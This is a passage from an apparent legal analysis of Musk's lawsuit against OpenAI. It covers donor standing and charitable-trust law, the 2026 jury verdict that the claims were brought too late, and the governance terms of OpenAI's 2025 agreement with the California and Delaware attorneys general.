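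The fraud claims avoided some of these problems, because a donor who attached no terms can still say that the recipient tricked him into giving. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had reassured him in 2017 and 2018 while secretly planning a for-profit, and the judge thought a jury could read Brockman's notes that way. But Musk also had to show that he believed the reassurances, and he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled." He kept paying the rent for three more years, which suggests either that Altman and Brockman had regained his trust or that he minded less than he later said.

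### Can a donor sue in California?

Even if there was a trust, Musk needed standing to enforce it. The state attorney general had declined to let him sue on the state's behalf as a relator, so he had to rely on his position as a donor. Both sides started from *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 decision by Justice Traynor of California's highest court. It allowed three trustees of a medical college to sue over what they saw as a breach of its charitable trust. According to Gonzalez Rogers, only the attorney general could bring such a case before then.

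Traynor reasoned that the attorney general might not learn of misconduct or might be too busy to act on it. He saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power" with suits by other responsible people. He added that donors who gave for particular purposes have an interest in how charities use their gifts. That passage supports Musk, but it was a side remark, because no donor was suing. OpenAI relied on another sentence in the same opinion, which says that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with "some reversionary interest in the trust property," meaning a right to get it back, can object.

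In the UCLA case, a nonprofit foundation called L.B. Research gave $1 million in 2000 for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school. The signed agreement listed the qualifications the professor must have and required yearly accounts. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the medical school at the University of California, San Francisco. The foundation later sued, claiming that UCLA had chosen an unqualified professor, taken fees it had not earned and refused to send the money to San Francisco.

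The trial court dismissed the case because it thought only the attorney general could sue. Vogel and two colleagues reversed. They read the agreement as a conditional contract, not a trust, and held that the donor could enforce it. They added that they would have let the donor sue even if the agreement had created a trust, because the attorney general's power does not deprive a donor of standing "in this type of case."

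OpenAI argued that "this type of case" meant one where the donor had kept a right to take the gift away from the recipient. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the money would have moved between University of California campuses and never back to the foundation. That was true, but the foundation had a signed agreement with a clause that took the money away from UCLA, and Musk had no signed agreement or such clause. She saw a similar interest in his right to advise the donor-advised funds, but that right only let him recommend grants and gave him no say over the money once OpenAI had it.

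The two sides also disagreed about whether California still followed the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* or now followed the third, which Gonzalez Rogers had to decide. The second, published in 1959, let people with a special interest enforce a charitable trust but expressly excluded the settlor and the settlor's heirs. Traynor had relied on that version. The third lets settlors sue.

She held that it had. A California appeals court noted in 2022 that the newer version had updated the section Traynor used, and other California courts look to it for guidance. OpenAI could not cite a case requiring courts to adopt it phrase by phrase. She also thought that the law can honor donors' reasonable expectations only if donors can sue.

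OpenAI objected that the 2022 case concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust and did not mention settlors. It said that no California court had endorsed the new rule for donors, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands without predicting changes. It also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 decision in which a California appeals court called it "well established" that a settlor who keeps no right to the property cannot enforce a charitable trust. Two federal judges in Los Angeles had read the UCLA case as giving no rights to a donor without an interest in the property.

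OpenAI probably described existing California case law more accurately than Musk did, and Gonzalez Rogers's order does not discuss *Patton*. Musk was more accurate about where the law was going. A California court could still rule either way, so a donor who wants to be sure of a right to sue there should get it in writing.

OpenAI also argued that California's statute on who may sue over a charitable trust applies only to charities incorporated in California, and that no court had ever applied it to one incorporated elsewhere. The judge applied it anyway, because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in the state. She thought Musk met the statute's test through his special interest and an arguably quasi-contractual one. The issue matters to other AI charities because many are incorporated in Delaware but work in California.

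### Does giving through a donor-advised fund end the claim?

OpenAI's most original argument was that Musk had never given it any cash, because the cash had come from YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI said that once he had paid them and they controlled the money, he had no more legal interest in it than anyone else. The Constitution lets people sue in federal court only over their own injuries, so, on OpenAI's argument, Musk could not sue over what happened to money that belonged to others.

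The argument relied on Philip Pinkert's unsuccessful suit over the fees that Schwab's charity took from his account. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2021) ruled against him because he had given up title to the money and control over it in exchange for an immediate tax deduction. Musk had also given up title and control in exchange for an immediate deduction.

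The appeals court upheld the result on a narrower ground in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The court did not decide whether a donor's right to advise on grants is any kind of legal right. According to Gonzalez Rogers's summary, Pinkert lost because he had never reserved a right to advise on the money that went to fees.

She found several differences between the two cases. Pinkert sued the charity that ran his account over a side issue, while Musk sued the final recipient for breaking the terms of the gift itself. Musk also relied on a right he had and had used, the right to recommend grants to OpenAI. The trial judge in Pinkert's case had distinguished it from the UCLA case, where the donor had given a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction. Musk said he was in the same position as the UCLA donor.

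Gonzalez Rogers also worried that OpenAI's rule, under which giving through an intermediary ends a donor's interest, would let only the attorney general and a few insiders enforce a large share of charitable trusts. The concern is real because donor-advised funds are so common among large donors.

Her answer does not fully address another of OpenAI's arguments, which was that if anyone created a trust when the money reached OpenAI, Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org did. They owned the money by then, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that they had attached any terms. Musk's payments to them were unconditional, as the tax rules require, so it is hard to see how Fidelity's gift to OpenAI could carry a condition from him unless Fidelity was in effect passing on his wishes. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have thought it was, because Musk advised each donation and the funds carried it out. Other judges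 may disagree, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### From "toss-up" to trial

Gonzalez Rogers had considered the trust claim earlier, when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from moving towards a for-profit structure until the case was over. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win, that he would suffer harm no later remedy could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favored him. A stronger showing on one point could partly make up for a weaker one on another.

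In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to grant Musk a preliminary injunction. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and disagreed with OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of any commitment to Musk. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit, and she found his chance of success "a toss-up." Her view of the other points depended on whether there was a trust. If there was one, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public, and fairness would favor Musk. She also agreed that using tax-subsidized donations to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. Musk had weakened his case on harm by offering $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February, a week after the hearing.

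Commentators disagreed about what the judge had left open. Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that the main obstacle was Musk's standing to sue. He quoted a former OpenAI employee who thought Musk's chance of winning would be "definitely over 75%" if he could establish standing. A pseudonymous blogger with no legal training objected in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* that the judge had already found standing sufficient for the time being, in a footnote. On the blogger's reading, the open question was whether Musk and OpenAI had ever created a trust, and the judge's remarks about the public interest applied only if they had.

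The blogger was right, because the footnote is clear and the judge made nearly everything she wrote in Musk's favor conditional. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took a similar view in *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He told NBC Bay Area that the judge thought there "might well be a charitable trust" but wanted more evidence.

By January 2026 the judge had more evidence, including Brockman's notes. OpenAI was now asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court grants only when the important facts are not in real dispute. The judge had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk, and she refused OpenAI's request on all four of his remaining claims against it. This is consistent with her ruling in March 2025, because a claim with an even chance of success should fall short of the standard Musk faced then,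 showing that he would probably win, and still keep OpenAI from showing that no reasonable jury could find for him.

The January ruling therefore left the question of whether Musk's gifts carried binding terms for trial. His claim failed there because he had brought it too late.

### What a written agreement would have settled

Musk and OpenAI spent more than a year arguing over points that a few pages could have covered in 2016. The UCLA agreement is a useful model, because it stated who could hold the professorship, what reports the donor would get and where the money would go if UCLA broke its word. An agreement for Musk's gifts could have dealt with the main disputes like this:

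| What the two sides disputed | What an agreement could have stated |
|---|---|
| Whether the gifts were restricted | The permitted use, with OpenAI's signature accepting it |
| Whether a for-profit subsidiary was allowed | A ban, or a limit on what the nonprofit could transfer to one |
| How open the research had to be | What OpenAI must publish and when, with any exceptions for safety |
| What would follow from a breach | Payment of a stated sum to another named charity |
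| Whether Musk could sue | An express right for him to enforce the terms |
| How he would learn of a breach | Written notice before any large transfer of assets |

Musk would also have had to consider how the money reached OpenAI. OpenAI said that Vanguard and Fidelity, like Schwab's charity, do not let donors attach material conditions. Musk could have given directly to OpenAI once it had its tax exemption, or asked the funds to put the terms into their own grant letters, though they could have refused.

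The clause about breach would have been the hardest to write. UCLA's $1 million was an endowment, so a court could still order the university to transfer it elsewhere years later. OpenAI spent Musk's money on salaries, computing and rent. By 2019 there may have been nothing left to transfer, and OpenAI could have argued that it was a nonprofit publishing its research when it spent the gift. To be of much use, the agreement would have had to cover the technology the money helped produce, or require OpenAI to pay an equal sum from its other funds.

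OpenAI might well have signed such a document in 2016, when its founders agreed on nearly everything and needed the money. It would then have had to ask Musk for a release before setting up the for-profit arm, and both sides would have had to say plainly what they wanted. But OpenAI might have gone ahead even if Musk had refused. If the agreement had set damages for a breach at the full $38 million, OpenAI could have paid them with less than 4% of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in July 2019.

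## The 2026 trial of Musk's claim: why it failed as too late

The jury that heard Musk's case in the spring of 2026 found that he had sued too late, which ended his case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether his gifts carried binding terms.

### The claims and what Musk wanted

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the change on a Friday, with jury selection due on Monday, April 27 (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, Musk went to trial on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Without the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that he had believed Altman's reassurances, but the argument over timing raised much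 the same question.

News reports put the sum Musk wanted for OpenAI's nonprofit at between $134 billion and $150 billion. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organization again. He added some of these demands only that April, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026), and OpenAI accused him of a "legal ambush."

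None of the money would have gone to Musk. When someone misuses charitable property, a court tries to restore the property, and any profit made from it, to the charitable purpose. The donor has already given the money away, and Musk claimed no right to get his back. The claim was so large because it included profits. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 3,500 times the amount donated, to gifts of $38 million.

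Musk still had something to gain, because he had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. An order that took $134 billion out of OpenAI's business and dismissed its chief executive would have helped xAI a lot.

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial in two. A jury of nine would first advise her on whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time, and she would then decide alone on any remedies. American judges traditionally decide claims about trusts themselves, so she did not have to follow the jury's advice, though she had said she probably would.

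### How the deadline worked

Musk sued OpenAI on August 5, 2024, and added Microsoft on November 14. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) set out the time limits that the judge told the jury to apply:

| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
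| Aiding the breach, against Microsoft | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he could bring it, even if he was never certain of a breach. The date when OpenAI acted therefore mattered less than the date when Musk learned enough about it. Under California's discovery rule, a plaintiff can sue later if he did not know, and could not have discovered with reasonable diligence, facts "that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm (quoted in Subburam, 2026, *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*).

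Most of the events he complained of happened before the cut-off dates:

| Date | Event | Bearing on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit arm | Musk had received the term sheet |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Musk admitted that he knew |
| September 2020 | Microsoft announces an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | Musk criticized OpenAI in public |
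| 2021 | Microsoft invests again | Musk said he saw no breach in this deal |
| August 5, 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim | |
| 2022 | OpenAI's valuation reaches $20 billion | Musk said he now realized that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion | Musk said this deal was the breach |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes the 2025 restructuring | No effect, because Musk had already sued |

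### What Musk knew, and when

The defendants relied heavily on a September 2020 tweet about OpenAI, in which Musk said that something seemed "like the opposite of open" and that the organization was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, cited it repeatedly. If Musk had reason to suspect a breach by then, his three years to sue ended in September 2023, and he would have been at least ten months late in suing OpenAI and more than a year late in suing Microsoft.

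OpenAI's lawyers also got Musk to confirm that he stopped his quarterly donations in 2017 and stopped paying the rent in 2020. This is weaker evidence, because a donor can stop giving for many reasons, and Musk had quarreled with the other founders over control.

Musk answered that he had worried but had let Altman reassure him. He testified that after the tweet, Altman texted him that OpenAI was "staying on the mission as a non-profit." Altman had also told him that investors in the for-profit arm understood "that they should never expect a profit." On the term sheet, Musk said a for-profit arm with capped returns did not violate the nonprofit's goal. He described three phases in his loss of trust, the last beginning around 2022, according to The Ringer (2026). His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 Microsoft deal a "horse of a different color."

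This answer was reasonable on nonprofit status but weak on openness, the other term Musk said he had attached to his gifts. By 2020 OpenAI was plainly sharing less of its technology. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) notes that it had released GPT-2 only in stages, then offered GPT-3 as a paid service and kept its inner workings secret. Musk had complained about the lack of openness himself, so he could hardly claim to have discovered it after August 2021.

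Musk had a better argument about nonprofit status, because in 2021 the nonprofit still controlled the company and OpenAI still capped investors' returns. But Molo also argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, when it began moving staff and intellectual property into the for-profit arm. The more convincing this argument was, the more likely the jury was to think that Musk should have sued earlier. Musk could reply that he had not known how much OpenAI had moved.

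The defendants were also in an awkward position, because they had to argue that Musk should have noticed a breach years earlier while denying that any breach had happened. The two arguments are compatible, since the defendants could say that if they had done anything wrong, they had done it openly in 2019 and 2020. Musk's own tweets about it made that case easier to argue to a jury.

OpenAI and Microsoft argued that Musk had sued too late when they asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the case and again when they asked for summary judgment. Both times she ruled that what Musk had known, and when, was a factual dispute for the jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

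Musk had first sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, but he withdrew that suit a few months later. His claim would probably have been too late even if he had continued that suit, because the cut-off for a three-year claim would have moved back only to February 2021, about five months after the tweet.

### The verdict

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, 2026. Meanwhile, the judge started hearing evidence on remedies, with Wazzan as the first witness. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he had been testifying for about an hour when a court official handed the judge a note at 10:23 saying that the jurors had finished.

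The verdict form had eight questions and began with the time limit. The jurors answered only two of them, both unanimously:

- Does the statute of limitations bar the claim for breach of charitable trust? Yes.
- Does it bar the claim for unjust enrichment? Yes.

After answering "yes," jurors had to skip the form's questions about who was at fault, according to Exlitem's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because without a trust claim there was no breach that Microsoft could have aided. The jurors also never considered OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which was that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

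Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Some accounts were unclear about this. For example, MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported a verdict that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" a trust, although the jurors had left that question blank.

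### A late claim or an unanswered question

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the result "substantive." He said Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor he couldn't beat in the market. In his closing argument, Savitt had defended time limits by telling the jurors that memories fade. By his team's count, witnesses had said they didn't remember something 150 to 200 times, nearly always on Musk's side.

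The jury's finding supports only part of this. The jurors found that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue before the cut-off dates, and he didn't sue. They made no finding about his motives. Other evidence bears on those, including his 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, which fits poorly with a wish to keep them in a nonprofit. But a competitor can have a good claim, and a donor with pure motives would also have lost after waiting as long as Musk did.

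Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He warned that the verdict would create "a precedent to loot charities," according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That overstates its effect, because a jury's finding about what Musk knew by 2021 sets no precedent for other donors and does not permit charities to do what he accused OpenAI of doing.

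He was right that the main question remains open. Murray and Andhov, who both teach law, wrote that a verdict on a time limit is about "timing, not purpose," and that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' duties. Musk could pay for years of litigation and had been on OpenAI's board, so few donors will be better placed to sue. The trial did at least make much evidence public. James Rubinowitz, who teaches about AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, said in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* that OpenAI had won but now had "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on record.

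### The appeal

Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has decided every claim in the case, and this trial covered only a few of Musk's. The judge had put his antitrust claims on hold when she set an early trial date, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him were also pending. Molo said in May that he expected to ask her permission to appeal before the remaining claims were decided.

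Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims. The first trial may have made those claims harder to win, because Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

Musk's chances on appeal look poor. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which he should have known of a breach is largely a factual matter. He would do better to argue that the judge gave the jury the wrong legal test, for instance by letting knowledge of the 2019 and 2020 events bar a claim over the 2023 deal. That would be a serious argument if the 2023 deal was a separate breach rather than another step in the same change. But The Ringer reported that both sides had agreed in advance to the instructions on the verdict form,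 and a party usually can't challenge instructions on appeal if it accepted them.

Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial. Musk would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI breached it, and OpenAI could challenge his standing again.

### The attorney general's ten years

California's attorney general has much more time to sue. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows ten years after the claim arises for actions to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. That period would run until March 2029 if OpenAI broke a trust when it created its for-profit arm in March 2019, and until 2033 if the breach was in the 2023 Microsoft deal.

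The difference makes sense, because an attorney general may not hear of a breach for years, while a donor who has sat on the board is more likely to notice. But the longer period is of little use to such a donor if the attorney general chooses not to sue. California's attorney general had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, and had negotiated with OpenAI over the 2025 restructuring.

### When a mission changes gradually

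A donor who sues at the first sign of change may be too early. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that the nonprofit was still in control. By 2023 he had a stronger case on the facts, but the time limit for suing had become a problem.

Suppose a donor in California gives the invented AI safety institute $1 million on the condition that it publish its research on deception. In 2027 the institute starts withholding some results. The donor complains by email, and the director replies that the institute remains committed to openness. In 2029 the institute sets up a company, and in 2031 it hands the company all its unpublished work. If the donor sues in 2032, the institute will produce the 2027 email and argue that the three years for suing ended in 2030. The donor will rely on the director's reply, as Musk relied on Altman's text, but may well lose.

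The donor should have asked in 2027 which results the institute was withholding, why, and whether it planned to sell them. A specific answer that later proved false would be much better evidence that the donor's delay was justified than a general assurance about the mission. The donor could also have asked for a tolling agreement to pause the deadline for suing while the two sides talked. If the institute had refused, the donor would still have had until 2030 to sue.

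A written contract would give the donor a little more time, because California generally allows four years to sue over one. If the contract also required the institute to publish its results every year, each missed year could count as a new breach with its own deadline. A donor who missed the first deadline might then still be able to sue over later breaches.

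## The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, had refused Musk relator status by mid-April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta did not sue OpenAI over its structure himself. He and Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, negotiated with OpenAI instead. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. In exchange, OpenAI accepted commitments on who controls the PBC and how its directors decide questions of safety.

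### Why two states had a say

Bonta's power depends on where a charity works and keeps its property. State law makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets in California, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI had accepted this supervision years earlier, when it filed a California charity registration form with its Delaware certificate of incorporation (OpenAI 2017).

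Jennings's power comes from that certificate. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit corporation, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. A decision that clearly threatens the purpose is beyond the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. Jennings could therefore have asked a court to stop a restructuring that OpenAI's board had voted for.

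State interventions like this are rare. Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they usually involve nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). California has a special statute for hospital sales, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it didn't apply to OpenAI. The attorneys general's main leverage was that they could go to court.

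OpenAI had a lot to lose from a long lawsuit, even one it expected to win. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion it had raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it turned into a more conventional company. The two attorneys general, like a donor who has not yet paid, could ask for more before the deal closed than afterwards.

### From the first plan to the final one

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first wrote to Bonta about OpenAI in January 2024 and sent four more letters that year. It argued that the nonprofit had come to approve whatever the business decided, and that the state should dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to other charities. Bonta's office began investigating around the spring of 2024. Jennings opened her review on October 9, after news reports that OpenAI planned to restructure.

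Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and support charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the plan, have OpenAI's charitable assets valued properly and transfer them to independent charities. That month, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) also petitioned both attorneys general in an open letter. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

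The open letter's main argument was that no price could compensate the charity for losing control of the company. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the signatories argued that a charity could do more to achieve this by controlling a leading AI company than by having a lot of money. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose most of their power over OpenAI, because attorneys general supervise charities, while only shareholders could sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose.

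OpenAI had said that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." The signatories answered that directors could already consider investors' interests when this helped the mission, so the change would only let them consider those interests at the mission's expense. I find this answer convincing, and OpenAI soon stopped defending the plan.

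On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it was "just not true" that OpenAI was considering converting to a for-profit. That was accurate by then, but the petitioners had written about the December plan, which was still OpenAI's position when they filed.

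In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that under the new plan, the nonprofit would control a company whose directors could put the mission second. The mission came first in the old for-profit arm, but Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

OpenAI gave the attorneys general formal notice of the restructuring on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when the deal closed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with what came before:

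| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
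| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus rights to more shares |

The group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan and still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### What the California memorandum requires

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them (paragraph 2). The nonprofit holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N, and would lose them if its board gave up those shares.

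The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote under the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the nonprofit would have to agree to remove a director without its support. This weakness is limited because the nonprofit would choose the replacements, but investors could still punish a director who they think takes the mission too seriously.

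Paragraph 7 adds a list of actions that need the nonprofit's written approval. They include changing the PBC's mission, selling the company or its material assets, and creating new shares that carry votes for directors.

The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's (paragraph 3), and the PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 (paragraph 4). In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and would need to be there to be legally binding.

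Giving the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit protects only what that mission contains. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on its tax returns six times in nine filings, and that the latest version has no reference to safety. These changes have limited effect on the agreement, because paragraph 3 refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate, which a tax return can't amend. But the paragraph fixes that mission only "as of the Recapitalization." The agreement doesn't require 21 days' notice if the nonprofit later changes its own certificate, though it does for a matching change to the PBC's.

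**Safety decisions.** Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, but tests suggest that criminals could use it to break into hospital computers. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's may not. They may still weigh profit when deciding what to charge for ChatGPT or whether to lobby against an AI law.

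Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum does not define beyond including everything the safety committee decides. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, feared that OpenAI would treat pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Release dates are the most worrying of these, because safety tests often take time, and a competitor may use that time to get ahead.

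The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models," even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release (paragraph 11). The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get (paragraph 10). Paragraph 9 also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to Bonta but did not have to publish it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

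The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs for its mission, without charge (paragraph 13). If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this is one of the strongest clauses in the memorandum. It would let the nonprofit demand, for example, researchers to check a safety claim that the company had made. But the same people sit on both boards, apart from Kolter at first, so the nonprofit's board is unlikely to demand help that the PBC's board would rather refuse.

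**Separate directors.** To reduce that overlap, at least one more current director must move to serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year (paragraph 14). Even then, only two directors would have no duties to the PBC. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each (paragraph 21). A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, with no employee role or compromising interests, but the PBC's board itself decides who qualifies (paragraph 15).

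The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter (paragraph 18). The memorandum does not specify what the public report must contain, so a report that only gave the number of ChatGPT users might satisfy the requirement.

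Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change (paragraph 20). If the nonprofit emails notice of a merger at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027, the notice counts as filed on Monday, March 8, and the nonprofit may consent no earlier than March 29, 21 days later. The 21 days don't start if the notice leaves out a material fact. The attorney general can't veto the merger under this paragraph, and would have to use that time to negotiate or to ask a judge to stop it.

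### Which terms a court could enforce

The commitments appear under the heading "Representations," directly followed by the words "It is therefore agreed." This wording is awkward because lawyers treat representations and promises differently. A representation is a statement that the other side relies on. If it is false, the other side may be able to withdraw from the deal or seek a remedy for having been misled. A promise creates a duty to do something, and a court can order the person who made it to do it.

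Several paragraphs are plainly promises, whatever the heading. OpenAI must give notice, pay for reviews, publish a yearly report, separate one more director from the PBC's board and train the rest. It must also send Bonta the safety committee's contract and warn him before materially changing the committee's authority. Each is a specific act that OpenAI has either done or not done. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accepted its jurisdiction. If OpenAI failed to publish a report, the attorney general could ask a judge there to order it to do so.

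Other paragraphs would be harder to enforce. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers (paragraph 12), but a judge would have no standard for deciding how much is enough. Paragraph 5 mostly restates duties that directors already have under Delaware law. The opening passages about creating jobs and expanding in California are expressions of intent. Paragraph 8 is in between. A judge could easily check whether the PBC's certificate contains the mission-only rule, but it would be hard to prove that a director secretly considered the share price.

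OpenAI made two representations in the strict sense. It stated that its information was accurate and complete, and that the restructuring was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta's promise not to object depends on these representations (paragraph 22), and he reserves all his rights (paragraph 28). If OpenAI had hidden something important, he or a successor could challenge the restructuring, but undoing it would be very difficult after investors had put in billions of dollars relying on it.

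The memorandum names two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, but many of the duties fall on the PBC, which did not sign in its own name. A clause binding the PBC directly would have been simpler. Without one, an attorney general would probably proceed against the nonprofit for failing to make the company comply, since the nonprofit has the power to replace the company's directors.

The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties, but a fixed fine would mean little to a company worth $500 billion, and a judge can punish a party that disobeys a court order. Damages would be of little use, since the state loses no money when OpenAI fails to hold a training course. The lack of an independent monitor seems more serious to me. The attorney general's office must judge OpenAI's compliance largely from what OpenAI tells it, and it can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only for changes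 that require 21 days' notice.

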